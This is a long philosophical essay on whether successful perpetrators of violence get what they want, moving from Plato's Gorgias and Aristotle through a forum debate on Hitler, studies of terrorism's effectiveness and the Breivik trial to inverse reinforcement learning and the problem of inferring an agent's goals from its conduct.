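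Brown and Shaw point out in *Socrates and Coherent Desire* (2024) that the conclusion is also conditional. The argument shows that tyrants can do what they think best without getting what they want, but not that this usually happens. To establish that, Socrates needs to show that killing and banishing people usually makes a tyrant worse off.

### The dagger and the throne

Polus retorts that Socrates would welcome the freedom to do as he thought fit, and would envy a man who used it to kill or rob someone. Socrates replies by imagining that he walks into a crowded market with a dagger under his arm and tells Polus that he has just acquired a tyrant's power, since anyone he thinks should die will die on the spot. He could burn down any house in Athens, or the dockyards and the fleet, in the same way. Polus denies that this is great power, because anyone who behaved like that would certainly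 be punished.

Socrates takes this as an admission that doing what one thinks fit is great power only when one benefits from it. This is a fair objection to Polus's original claim, because the man with the dagger can achieve one goal, killing whoever is in front of him, but loses nearly everything else he wants. But the example shows only that a killer needs to avoid punishment, and Polus can reply that a tyrant does avoid it.

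Polus therefore gives the example of a real ruler, Archelaus, who seized the throne of Macedon in 413 BC and held it until his death in 399. According to Polus, Archelaus was the son of a slave and had no right to rule. He invited Alcetas, his uncle and master, to his court with Alcetas's son, got them drunk, drove them away by night and murdered them. He then drowned the rightful heir, his seven-year-old half-brother, in a well, and told the boy's mother that her son had fallen in while chasing a goose. Polus remarks sarcastically that some Athenians, starting with Socrates, would presumably rather be any other Macedonian than Archelaus.

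Archelaus was capable as well as lucky. The historian Thucydides credited him with doing more for Macedon's roads and army than all eight kings before him, and the playwright Euripides was a guest at his court. Socrates is unmoved. He says that he has never met Archelaus and can't tell whether he is happy without knowing whether he is just, but that Archelaus is wretched if he is unjust.

### Does "want" change its meaning?

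Many readers think the argument relies on two senses of "want". In one sense, Williams's man who mistakes petrol for gin wants to drink what is in his glass, because he takes it to be gin. In another sense he doesn't, because he wants gin and the glass contains none. Similarly, when Polus agrees that people want good things, he may mean only that they want what *they regard* as good. But Socrates concludes that a tyrant doesn't do what he wants if the killing is *in fact* bad for him. If the meaning of "want" has changed between the two steps, the conclusion doesn't follow. Kevin McTighe made this objection in 1984. He took Socrates to be undermining Polus's confidence in his own wisdom, not stating a theory of desire.

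Wolfsdorf replies that the meaning stays the same. Polus agreed that wisdom, health and wealth *are* good, not just that people think so. Plato himself did not rank health and wealth with wisdom, but Wolfsdorf thinks he let Socrates use the conventional list to keep the discussion on means. On this reading the argument is consistent but modest, because if wealth is a good and Archelaus's murders made him rich, then he did what he wanted.

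Terry Penner defended a much bolder reading in 1991. As Wolfsdorf reports it, Penner's Socrates holds that everyone's ultimate goal is their own real happiness, even if that differs from what they think it is. Penner compared this with how most parents want what is really best for their child, knowing that it may differ from what they now think best. People may likewise want what is really best for themselves. On this view, an action includes its consequences. A tyrant who murders a rival in the false belief that it will make him happy did not want that action, because it includes the unhappiness it brings him. In *Inequality, Intention, and Ignorance*, Penner describes the good that everyone seeks as the greatest available to them over the rest of their lives.

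The comparison with parents is persuasive up to a point. Few people would say that they want only what they currently believe will make them happy, whether or not it will. But a mother who wants her son to become a lawyer because she thinks it best for him really does want that, even if he would be miserable. Her mistake gives her a reason to give up the desire, so she must have it. Brown and Shaw add that if the real facts determine what a tyrant wants, they might be expected to determine what he thinks best as well. He would then fail to do even what he thinks best, although Socrates says that tyrants constantly do what they think best. If the facts determine only what he wants, Penner has to explain why the two cases differ.

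Penner's reading would also make the independence claim false. If everyone's ultimate goal is real happiness, only one final goal is possible, so no one has a bad one and the coherent Caligula could not exist. Archelaus and Socrates would want the same thing, and Archelaus would be much worse at getting it. But the premise that everyone ultimately wants real happiness is a claim about human psychology, and it is hard to reconcile with people who knowingly ruin their own lives for revenge or give them up for someone else.

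### Wanting as a kind of knowledge

Segvic, in *No One Errs Willingly* (2006), admits that Socrates uses "want" in an unusual sense. On her account, a person wants to do something in this sense only if she wants to do it in the ordinary sense and also recognises that it is the good or right thing to do. A belief that happens to be correct isn't enough. Segvic compares wanting with perceiving. Someone with a mental image of a tree perceives a tree only if the tree produced the image in the right way. Likewise, a tyrant who is wrong about the value of killing a rival desires to kill him but doesn't want to in Socrates' sense.

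Segvic thinks that Socrates and Polus are still talking about the same thing, because she takes Socrates to be making a claim about the underlying structure of human motivation, which Polus can dispute. Wolfsdorf objects that nothing in the passage suggests a special sense of "want". Polus could also reply more simply by accepting Socrates' use of "want" and saying that he admires people who can do as they *please*. Segvic's definition implies that Archelaus didn't want to kill his uncle, but not that he was left with an unsatisfied longing.

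Brown and Shaw try to find such a longing in the tyrant's own attitudes. They suggest that what a person wants, in Socrates's sense, is what would seem best to him if he reasoned his way to a coherent set of beliefs and desires. We sometimes talk about belief this way. If a friend speaks scornfully of a colleague he has respected for years, we may tell him that he doesn't really think that, basing this on his other beliefs and not just our own opinion. Similarly, a tyrant may banish someone for revenge without thinking about whether revenge makes for a good life. If asked, he would say that he wanted to live well, and wanted revenge only as part of living well.

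Of the three defences, this one does most to answer the charge of equivocation. It starts with what the tyrant already cares about, as Williams's theory of reasons does, but it has to assume that reflection would lead him from there to what is really good. Brown and Shaw say that Socrates bases this assumption on experience, since everyone he has questioned shares certain beliefs and desires. They accept that he has not questioned everyone. A single tyrant who remained content with his murders after full reflection would be a counterexample.

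### How much depends on justice

This shows that Archelaus failed to get what he wanted only if his crimes were bad *for him*. Socrates says they were, because doing wrong is the greatest of evils. He also says that a wrongdoer who escapes punishment is worse off than one who doesn't. Polus asks him to imagine a man caught plotting to become a tyrant. His captors rack and castrate him, burn out his eyes, torture his wife and children in front of him, and finally crucify him. Polus asks whether this man would be happier than if he had escaped and become a tyrant. Socrates answers that neither man would be happy, but the successful tyrant would be more wretched.

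Plato has Socrates argue that doing wrong is worse than suffering it. Polus thinks that suffering wrong is worse, but he admits that doing wrong is more shameful. He also agrees that if one thing is more shameful than another, it must be more painful, more harmful or both. Wrongdoers are not in more pain than their victims. So doing wrong must be more harmful, and therefore worse.

A common objection is that Socrates doesn't specify who suffers the harm. He had explained the beauty of bodies partly by the delight they give to people who look at them, so an action might be shameful because of what it does to other people. The drowning of a child is shameful because of the harm to the child, but it doesn't follow that the drowning harmed Archelaus.

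Later in the dialogue, Socrates argues that a person's good consists in having a well-ordered soul, and that justice is part of that order. Brown and Shaw use this to explain why tyrants do worse than other people. Fear of punishment keeps most people from serious injustice, but a tyrant is free to do as he thinks fit, so he can damage himself more. This would explain how a man could have the least power in a city where everyone fears him. But Archelaus seems to have had enough order in his soul to plan several murders and reform an army. Socrates needs to show that someone that disciplined can still lack a kind of order that matters more to him.

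The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about justice. Without that premise, it applies only to tyrants who blunder, and a Humean can accept it. The premise implies that Archelaus is badly off whatever "want" means, and the argument about wanting adds that he has failed by his own standard, since he was trying to make his life go well. This addition follows only if he was trying to get a life that really was good, and not just the life he had in mind.

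### Aristotle on cleverness and practical wisdom

Plato's pupil Aristotle found a way to condemn a man like Archelaus without denying his ability. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book VI, chapters 12 and 13), he describes cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set oneself. Cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble, but is mere villainy if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good goal.

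Aristotle argues that nobody can be practically wise without being good. Practical reasoning starts from a view of what is best, and he thinks that only a good person sees this correctly, because vice distorts people's view of it. He also thinks that virtue needs practical wisdom. Someone who is naturally generous or brave but lacks judgement may do a lot of harm, just as a powerful man who can't see will fall heavily.

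Earlier in the same book, Aristotle says that a bad man may calculate well and get what he set out for, and so have deliberated correctly in a sense, although what he has got is a great evil. He also contrasts practical wisdom with the crafts, in which an expert who makes a mistake on purpose is better than one who makes it by accident. A person who does wrong on purpose is not practically wiser than one who does it by accident. A physician who used her knowledge to poison someone would still be a skilled physician, but she could not show practical wisdom by doing it.

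Aristotle says that virtue makes the target right and practical wisdom makes the means right. Some scholars think that he leaves the choice of final goals to character and upbringing, which would make his view of reason similar to Hume's. Segvic disagreed. Wolfsdorf (2010) explains in his review of her essays, *From Protagoras to Aristotle*, that she thought deliberation also shapes what people want for its own sake. But even if character supplies the goals, Aristotle still disagrees with Hume, because he thinks that a vicious person is *deceived* about what is best, and Hume thought that a passion could not be mistaken in that way.

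Segvic also attributed to Aristotle the view that good action requires both aiming at the right goal and achieving it. On that reading, the mistaken physician's action falls short even though she had the right goal and chose her means sensibly. Luck would then affect the ethical value of an action, which Socrates would not have accepted.

A Humean may suspect that "practical wisdom" is just a name for cleverness plus a goal that Aristotle approves of. This is partly right, since requiring practical wisdom to have a good goal does not show that cleverness requires one. But because Aristotle allows cleverness to serve bad goals, his account has an advantage over the one in the *Gorgias*. It lets us say that a tyrant is good at getting what he is after. Alcetas needed to know this about his nephew Archelaus, and hearing that Archelaus had no real power would not have helped him. People who live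 under a modern regime like Archelaus's need the same information.

Aristotle therefore partly separates judging someone's goals from judging how well they pursue them. We can call Archelaus clever without deciding whether he should have wanted the throne, and Aristotle's account of cleverness doesn't imply that bad people have less of it. This fits the independence claim. But Aristotle rejects the no-standard claim, and he thinks we must judge someone's goals before we can call them practically wise.

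The two accounts also differ about what an observer needs to know. If Socrates is right, she can't find out what a tyrant wants by watching or questioning him unless she also knows what is good. On Aristotle's account, she must know what goal he has set himself before she can judge whether he achieved it, but she doesn't need to know what is good.

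## Judging successful perpetrators of violence

Like Archelaus, modern dictators and terrorists can be good at getting what they want. But calling them "rational" is ambiguous, and listeners may hear it as praise.

An argument in December 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about how to reason better, mixed several meanings of the word. Alyssa Vance (2009), in *On the Power of Intelligence and Rationality*, accepted that intelligence had made humans dominant over other species, and science had made Western Europe dominant over other civilisations. She doubted that either does as much for an individual. Her example was Adolf Hitler, who achieved much of what he wanted although many of his beliefs made no sense. She wrote that he and his party were generally incompetent, superstitious and insane, yet took over a country of tens of millions of people within fifteen years. She knew of no small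 group that had done anything similar by careful thought.

### "Rationalists should win"

Vance was challenging a slogan of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder. In *Rationality is Systematized Winning* (2009), Yudkowsky explained that the slogan came from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A being called Omega offers someone two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if Omega predicted that she would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Omega has already made its prediction, and its predictions have been right 99 times out of 100.

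According to Yudkowsky, philosophers usually advise taking both boxes, because nothing the chooser does now can change what is in them. But if Omega is equally good at predicting everyone, people who take only the opaque box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000. Yudkowsky thought that if a supposedly irrational way of choosing predictably does better, we should reconsider which way is rational. He wanted to stop people from repeatedly losing while consoling themselves that they had reasoned well.

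The word "systematized" matters because a sensible choice can turn out badly, as the mistaken physician found. One commenter imagined a bet on two dice that have already landed out of sight. It pays $100 if they total less than 5 and costs $10 if they total more than 5. The chance of winning is 6/36 and the chance of losing is 26/36, so the bet is worth about $9.44 on average. Someone who wants money and knows only this should accept, although she will lose about 72% of the time. Her choice is rational even if an onlooker has glimpsed a six and knows she will lose. If she lost fifty such bets in a row, however, she should suspect that the dice are unfair. In 2023 Yudkowsky restated his point in roughly this spirit, saying that how much people are winning is a check on how rational they can claim to have been.

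In the discussion of her post, Vance explained that by "rationality" she meant having accurate beliefs about the world. In that sense, Hitler's career could show that people sometimes succeed with badly mistaken beliefs, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's slogan. Some of her critics used the word for whatever reliably achieves one's goals. No career could then show that an irrational method reliably works, because any method that reliably works counts as rational. One reader complained that this settled the argument by definition.

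### How Hitler came to power

People on the forum objected to Vance's account of the Nazis' rise, and historians would reject much of it. She compared the ability to shout effectively at a crowd to the ability to roll one's tongue, since neither depends on true beliefs. But Hitler worked hard at public speaking. Ian Kershaw's biography describes how the army sent him on a political course in Munich in 1919, where a lecturer noticed his talent, and then had him lecture soldiers. He later had his photographer, Heinrich Hoffmann, photograph him rehearsing gestures so that he could study the effect. He learned a lot about what moved an audience, even though his beliefs about race were false.

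Hitler also learned from failure. He went to prison after trying to seize power by force in November 1923, and then competed in elections. His party won 2.6% of the vote in May 1928, 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932, while unemployment rose to about six million.

Other people's mistakes also helped Hitler. The Nazi Party's share of the vote fell to 33.1% in November 1932. Henry Ashby Turner, in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996), emphasised that the party was in serious trouble by the end of that year, and that the conservatives around President Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor in January 1933 because they expected to control him. If they had refused, he might now be an obscure failure, with the same beliefs and skills.

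Vance also argued that the Nazis were hopeless at governing, and cited the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. A commenter replied with Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), an economic history of the regime. Tooze argues that Speer's story of an armaments miracle was largely propaganda that exaggerated his achievements. The regime had rival agencies and feuding officials, but it also rearmed very quickly. Its leaders were better at some things than others, so a single label such as "incompetent" leaves out most of what an opponent would have needed to know.

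### Measuring a regime by its own goals

Michael Vassar, another participant, answered that Hitler had failed at all his goals except harming Jews and Slavs, and had not fully achieved even those. Others thought his rise was a remarkable success however it ended. They disagreed partly because they were judging him at different dates. By the autumn of 1941 Hitler had overturned the peace settlement of 1919 and controlled most of continental Europe. By May 1945 he was dead, foreign armies occupied Germany, and the country was about to lose roughly a quarter of its pre-war territory. Because he had wanted a lasting empire in eastern Europe, the later date is the right one for judging whether he achieved that goal.

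Some commenters said that the Nazis would have done better without their crazier ideas, such as their determination to kill the Jews. One participant objected that these ideas included the regime's main goals, and that nobody can measure how well a group achieved its goals by leaving some of them out. The participant was right about measurement, and the consequence is horrible. By the regime's own standard, the Nazis and their collaborators achieved a large partial success when they murdered about six million Jews, around two-thirds of the Jews of Europe.

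The word "success" implies no approval here, though it sounds wrong because we seldom use it without some. If the goal is genocide, every step towards it makes things worse. A historian who refused to say that the regime set out to commit the murders and largely did so would make them harder to understand, without condemning them any more strongly.

### Was the genocide a means?

Another commenter argued that the regime was irrational even by its own standards. In this view, the Nazis wanted to exclude Jews, and later to kill them, to make Germany stronger, but the killing became an end in itself and weakened Germany. This would be an example of a more general error, in which pursuing a means undermines the goal it was meant to serve.

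The historical record only partly supports this account. In a letter of September 1919, one of his earliest surviving political writings, Hitler wrote that the final aim of antisemitism must be the removal of the Jews altogether. Saul Friedländer, in *Nazi Germany and the Jews* (1997), describes a "redemptive" antisemitism, in which Germany's salvation depended on getting rid of the Jews. If Friedländer is right, their removal was never just one policy among others for strengthening the state.

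German policy did change its method, moving from forced emigration through plans for mass expulsion to systematic murder, as Christopher Browning traces in *The Origins of the Final Solution* (2004). Browning places the crucial decisions in the summer and autumn of 1941, when Nazi leaders were elated by what looked like victory, whereas some historians, according to one commenter, see the murders as a reaction to setbacks in the war against the Soviet Union. Killing was a means in that it replaced other ways of removing the Jews, but that doesn't show that it defeated the goal it served.

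The murder of Jews damaged the Nazi regime's other goals. In September 1942 the German general commanding in occupied Poland protested that taking away Jewish workers would harm war production. Heinrich Himmler, who was directing the murders, overruled him, and the general lost his post. The deportations burdened the railways less than people often suppose. Alfred Mierzejewski, a historian of the German railways, found that deportation trains made up a very small part of the traffic. Himmler knew about the conflict over workers and chose the killing. His choice could reflect a consistent ranking of goals, however monstrous, or a delusion that Jewish labourers were a military threat.

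A participant in the forum discussion also suggested that the Nazis would have been more successful if they had delayed the genocide until they had resources to spare. This may be true as a claim about strategy, but criticizing the murders only as a waste of resources leaves out what was wrong with them, since they would have been just as wrong if they had helped Germany win.

### Winners as a selected sample

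Several commenters also objected that Vance's argument started from a winner. Many reckless groups try to take over countries. Nearly all fail and are soon forgotten, but if enough try, a few will succeed, however poor their methods. One commenter in *On the Power of Intelligence and Rationality* argued similarly that if a million irrational people set out to be film stars and ten succeed, irrationality is still a bad strategy.

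Vance replied that luck doesn't fully explain the pattern. Luck matters in acting, but successful actors are still unusually attractive, and successful basketball players are nearly all tall. If rationality helped much, successful political groups should likewise be unusually rational.

A made-up example shows what is right in each argument. Suppose that 1,000 reckless groups and 10 careful ones try to seize power in different countries. Each reckless group has a 1% chance of success and each careful one a 20% chance.

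| | Groups that try | Chance of success | Expected winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Careful | 10 | 20% | 2 |

In this example, careful groups are twenty times as likely to succeed, yet only 2 of the 12 winners are careful. Vance is right that winners should be more careful than the other groups that tried. Careful groups make up about 1% of those that try and 17% of those that win. But it doesn't follow that winners will be more careful than people in general, because careful people may look at the odds and decide not to try. Basketball is different because being tall makes people more likely to take up the game.

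To find out whether recklessness pays, a researcher would need to know about the groups that failed.

### Do armed groups get what they want?

Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing many armed groups, but they still disagree about what counts as success. Robert Pape (2003), in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, collected reports of every suicide attack from 1980 to 2001 that he could find. He counted 188 and assigned 179 of them to 16 campaigns. A campaign was a series of attacks that one group, or several cooperating groups, carried out to achieve an announced political goal.

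Pape allowed that individual attackers might be irrational but argued that their leaders were not. His main evidence was the timing of the attacks. In 1995, for example, the Palestinian group Hamas held back while other Palestinians negotiated an Israeli withdrawal from West Bank towns. It attacked when its leaders thought Israel was stalling, and stopped after Israel sped up the withdrawal. One of its leaders then said that violence was a means and not a goal. This is good evidence of instrumental rationality.

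Eleven of the campaigns had ended by December 2001. Pape recorded some concession after six of them:

| Campaign | Announced goal | What the target did |
|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah, 1983 | US and France out of Lebanon | Withdrew completely |
| Hezbollah, 1983–85 | Israel out of Lebanon | Withdrew partly |
| Tamil Tigers, 1990–94 | Sri Lanka to accept a Tamil state | Negotiated |
| Hamas, 1994 | Israel out of Palestine | Withdrew partly from Gaza |
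| Hamas, 1994–95 | Israel out of Palestine | Withdrew partly from the West Bank |
| Hamas, 1997 | Israel out of Palestine | Released a Hamas leader |

The success rate is 6 out of 11 (55%) if any concession counts, but 1 out of 11 (9%) if a group has to achieve its announced goal in full. Pape argued that in every dispute except the one in Turkey, the terrorists' cause gained more after they turned to suicide attacks than before, and that their leaders could reasonably conclude that the attacks had helped. He did not claim that the groups got everything they wanted. However, a concession that follows an attack may have other causes, and freeing the prisoner released in 1997 was not Hamas's stated goal.

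Max Abrahms (2006), in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He studied the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001, and counted 42 goals among their stated objectives. He rated each outcome as a total, partial or limited success, or no success. He counted total and partial successes as successes, and limited ones as neither success nor failure. He credited terrorism with every success, even where something else, such as a peace process, might have contributed. The groups still succeeded in only 3 of the 42 cases, or 7%, which rises to 17% if limited successes are included. He compared this with economic sanctions, which have a reputation for weakness but achieved their aims 34% of the time in a leading study.

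Hezbollah achieved two of the three successes, first by driving out foreign peacekeepers and later by driving Israeli forces from southern Lebanon. The third is the Tamil Tigers' control of part of Sri Lanka, which Abrahms called a partial success. Pape recorded "no change" for the Tigers' campaign of 1995 to 2000 because he looked at how the government responded. In 2009, after both studies, the Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tigers and retook all their territory.

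### Soldiers, civilians and small numbers

Abrahms thought that the choice of targets explained the difference between success and failure. His data, sorted by goal and by target, look like this:

| Objectives | Total or partial success | Limited success | No success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial (8) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Ideological (25) | 0 | 3 | 22 |
| Other (9) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Groups attacking mainly military targets (14) | 3 | 1 | 10 |
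| Groups attacking mainly civilians (28) | 0 | 3 | 25 |

He suggested that governments infer what a group wants from what it does. In his view, when a group kills civilians, governments conclude that it wants to destroy their society, whatever it says, and so see no point in making concessions. The table fits this explanation, but all three successes also involved territorial objectives. Of the eight territorial objectives, five belonged to groups that mainly attacked military targets and three to groups that mainly attacked civilians. If three successes fell at random among the eight, all three would go to groups that mainly attacked military targets about 18% of the time. The successes also came from only two groups, so the evidence for his explanation is weaker than the contrast between 3 and 0 makes it look.

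The finding that terrorism never works also depends on defining terrorism as attacks on civilians. None of the groups that relied on such attacks succeeded, but a few groups that attacked soldiers and sometimes killed civilians did. Counting those groups as terrorists rather than guerrillas would change the finding.

The list of groups was a sensible choice because it prevented Abrahms from picking famous victories, but it may be biased against groups that won. A group that wins outright usually becomes a government or disbands, so it is unlikely to be on a list of active terrorist organisations decades later. The National Liberation Front, which won Algerian independence from France in 1962, isn't on it. *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), by Seth Jones and Martin Libicki, used a less restricted sample of 268 groups that had ended, and found that only about 10% had ended in victory.

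Pape's sample also contains only cases in which groups used suicide attacks, as Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008) point out in *Design, inference, and the strategic logic of suicide terrorism*. They show that we can learn very little from such data about whether occupation or religious extremism leads groups to adopt the tactic. It is also hard to tell from the sample whether suicide attacks work, because we need to know how similar groups fared without them.

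Even if the 7% figure were reliable, it would not show that the groups were irrational. Abrahms says that his data challenge the view that terrorism is "strategically rational", but he explains in a note that he means what the economist Herbert Simon called substantive rationality, the actual achievement of given goals. (The term can also mean responding to reasons.) Whether a weak group with a 7% chance of success from terrorism chose its means well depends on its alternatives. It might have been choosing correctly if anything else gave it a 2% chance, but it was choosing badly if peaceful protest would have given it a 30% chance.

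Success doesn't settle whether a group's goals were legitimate. Pape observed that terrorists often want what most of their community wants, such as the withdrawal of a foreign army, and differ mainly in how useful they think violence is. Self-government may be a legitimate goal, but its popularity doesn't make it one. Even the best cause would not justify blowing up a bus full of commuters, so anyone judging these groups has to judge their means as well as their goals.

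### Fighting for company

Both studies took political goals more or less as the groups announced them. Abrahms (2008) later questioned this in *What Terrorists Really Want*. He argued that many groups do things that make little sense if they are pursuing their political demands, such as rejecting compromises that would give them much of what they ask for, attacking rivals who share their platform, and carrying on after the original grievance has gone. He proposed that people mostly join and stay for close ties with other members. He cited a study of Turkish militants in which respondents were ten times as likely to say they had joined because their friends were members as because of the group's ideology.

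If comradeship is the goal, the same conduct looks much more effective. Rejecting a compromise that would end the fighting makes sense, because the compromise would also break up the group. A campaign that fails to achieve its stated aim for thirty years can still give members company throughout. Members' stated goal would then differ from the goal that guides them, possibly without their realising it.

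The proposal doesn't explain on its own why these people chose violence, since they could have found friends more safely in a football club. It also fits Pape's evidence badly, since Hamas seems to have started and stopped its attacks in response to what Israel did. A member's reason for joining also need not be the organisation's goal. Soldiers may enlist with their friends and fight for each other while their army tries to capture a city.

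More generally, this kind of explanation is risky because if we choose a group's goal after seeing what it did, we can nearly always find one that makes it look effective. Comradeship is a serious hypothesis only because it predicts things we can check separately, such as how people join and when groups disband.

### Later evidence

Abrahms (2012) noted that around the turn of the century political scientists commonly believed that terrorism often wins major concessions, but that several later studies argued that it is politically ineffective. In his own later work on about 125 campaigns by armed groups, some 30% of the campaigns won at least partial compliance with at least one demand, which is an easier test than the one he used in 2006. Campaigns against military targets again did much better than campaigns against civilians.

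Virginia Page Fortna, in *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015), compared rebel groups that used terrorism in civil wars with rebel groups that didn't. The groups that used it were less likely to win or to obtain a negotiated settlement, but their wars lasted longer. Terrorism may therefore help a group survive while making its political goal harder to reach. However, Jakana Thomas's *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014), a study of civil conflicts in Africa, found that governments were more likely to negotiate with rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks, and made more concessions to them.

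These findings can be partly reconciled, because a group can gain a place in negotiations without achieving its goals. On balance, the evidence suggests that attacks on civilians seldom achieve a group's main political goals, although they may bring attention, smaller concessions or survival. Whether a particular group is effective depends on which of these outcomes it wanted most.

### The Breivik trial

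On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in the government quarter of Oslo, then shot dead 69 others at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. He had planned the attacks for years, and had rented a farm to buy fertiliser for the bomb without arousing suspicion. He admitted the killings. The main question at his trial was whether he had been psychotic, because Norwegian law at the time did not allow courts to punish anyone who was psychotic when they committed a crime. The rule applied regardless of whether the psychosis had caused the crime or how well the person had planned it.

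The court appointed two psychiatrists, Torgeir Husby and Synne Sørheim, who concluded in November 2011 that Anders Breivik had paranoid schizophrenia. They based this partly on his claim to belong to an order of Knights Templar with the right to decide who should live and die, his belief that he might one day rule Norway, and the strange words he used. After heavy public criticism of their report, the court appointed two more psychiatrists, Agnar Aspaas and Terje Tørrissen, who reported in April 2012 that he had a narcissistic personality disorder but was not psychotic.

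The two pairs of psychiatrists disagreed partly about what to compare his ideas with. Taken alone, his belief that a civil war was under way in Europe and that he was a commander in it sounds like a delusion. But other people on the far right also believed that European politicians were conspiring to hand the continent over to Muslims, and some of the words he seemed to have invented appeared on extremist websites. The police found no evidence that his order existed, and the second pair took his claims about it as boasting and fantasy, not psychosis.

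In August 2012 the court unanimously found him sane and sentenced him to 21 years of preventive detention, which courts can extend for as long as he remains dangerous. The judges thought the first report had paid too little attention to the extremist culture his ideas came from.

This is a defensible way to distinguish an ideology from a delusion, but it doesn't make the ideology any more reasonable. A false belief is no better supported because thousands of people share it. Worsnip's flat-earther, for example, holds a belief that many others share and need not be psychotic. The finding that Breivik was sane meant that he was responsible for what he did. It didn't mean that his beliefs fitted the evidence or that he had any reason to kill.

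Breivik wanted the court to find him sane because he feared that a diagnosis would discredit his cause. Some of his opponents may have wanted a diagnosis for the same reason. Both would have been treating a medical question as a verdict on his politics. If he had been psychotic, his victims' deaths would have been no less terrible, and people would still have needed to answer his political claims on their merits.

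### Coolness in a scoundrel

Breivik described the shootings in court with very little emotion, and said he had used meditation to train himself out of his feelings. Husby and Sørheim had taken his flat manner as a possible symptom. Many people who watched the trial thought it made him a worse person.

Kant had described this reaction in the *Groundwork*, while arguing that only a good will is good without qualification. He argued that moderation, self-control and calm reflection can become extremely bad when the will is bad, even though they seem to be part of a person's worth. A scoundrel's coolness, he wrote, makes him "far more dangerous" and also "immediately more abominable in our eyes" than he would be without it.

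A calm murderer is more dangerous because he makes fewer mistakes. Kant's word "immediately" means that we also find the coolness hateful in itself, not only because of the harm it makes possible. One explanation is that a man who kills in a rage may be acting against his settled values, whereas one who kills calmly has had every chance to think about it and has gone ahead.

In a series of experiments reported in *When It's Bad to Be Friendly and Smart* (2016), Justin Landy, Jared Piazza and Geoffrey Goodwin found that people thought competence and sociability highly desirable in moral people but less so in immoral ones. People valued moral traits regardless of what other moral traits the person had. The researchers explain that someone's morality indicates what he is likely to intend, while his competence and sociability indicate how likely he is to carry it out.

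Their results support Kant's view that the value of a talent depends on what its owner will do with it. People could hardly react this way unless they could recognise competence without approving of the goal. But the danger a perpetrator poses may fully explain the results. Competence also isn't the same as coolness, since a clumsy murderer can be perfectly calm.

A better test of "immediately" would be a scoundrel who can no longer hurt anyone. Suppose two men committed the same murder, one in a fury and the other completely calm, and both are now paralysed. If the calm one still seems worse, the reason can't be that we fear what he will do next.

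## Working out the goal from the conduct

An agent's actions depend on both its goal and how it pursues that goal. This is why the onlooker who saw a man stir a harmless powder into a guest's wine couldn't tell whether he was an inept poisoner or a competent host, and why a terrorist group's conduct can fit more than one goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the onlooker could know what the man would do in every possible situation and still not know what he wanted, so watching him for longer would not be enough. If they are right, the separate-evidence claim is false.

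### Planners and rewards

Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. The argument uses three terms:

- A *policy*, π, specifies what the agent does in every situation.
- A *reward function*, R, assigns a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation. Higher numbers mean that the agent wants the result more.
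- A *planner*, p, is a map from reward functions to policies. For any reward function, it gives the policy that the agent would follow if that were what it wanted.

The planner includes all of the agent's skill, habits and mistakes. An agent with planner p and reward function R follows the policy p(R). A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Suppose an observer knows the agent's policy π completely. To find the agent's goal, she has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R, which is like having to name two numbers when she knows only that their product is 12. She can't do this, because any reward function is compatible with π if it is paired with a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Conduct alone therefore doesn't rule out any goal.

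### One choice, three explanations

A planner that ignores the agent's wishes may seem like a cheat, but others lead to the same difficulty. Suppose that a woman at a patient's bedside has two bottles, one of medicine and one of poison, and gives the patient the medicine. Let R be the reward function of someone who wants the patient to live. At least three explanations fit her choice:

| Explanation | Reward for medicine | Reward for poison | Planner | Choice |
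|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healer (R) | +1 | −1 | Takes the highest reward | Medicine |
| Bungling poisoner (−R) | −1 | +1 | Takes the lowest reward | Medicine |
| Rule-follower (no goal) | 0 | 0 | Gives medicine whatever the rewards | Medicine |

The bungling poisoner is a strange character. A merely careless poisoner would pick up the poison about half the time, but this one fails every time, so she must be able to tell which bottle holds the poison and then avoid it. Still, her conduct provides no evidence against the bungling-poisoner explanation, because all three explanations predict that she will give medicine to the next thousand patients too.

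The same reversal works for any agent. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative, then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel.

The choice of explanation matters to anyone who wants to help her. Suppose that she falls ill and a colleague takes over, intending to do whatever would best satisfy her wishes:

| The colleague | If she is a healer | If she is a bungling poisoner | If she has no goal |
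|---|---|---|---|
| Gives medicine | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gives poison | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 on average | 0 on average | 0 |

*Regret* is the difference between the best possible result and the result of the colleague's choice. If he guesses wrongly between the first two explanations, the regret is 2, the highest possible here. Tossing a coin limits the average regret to 1, and no other method guarantees less. Tom Everitt and others proved more generally in 2017 that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function for which the regret is at least half the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann use this theorem.

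The colleague should give the medicine. But if he does so because curing people is good and killing them is wrong, he is judging her possible goals rather than working out which one she has.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

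By this measure, the bungling poisoner is hardly more complicated than the healer, since a programmer can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs. If this makes the program 3 bits longer and the observer halves her confidence for each extra bit, she will favour the healer by only 8 to 1. That leaves a probability of about 11% that the woman's goal is the opposite of what it seems. The margin also depends on the programming language, and in some languages the reversed explanation might be shorter.

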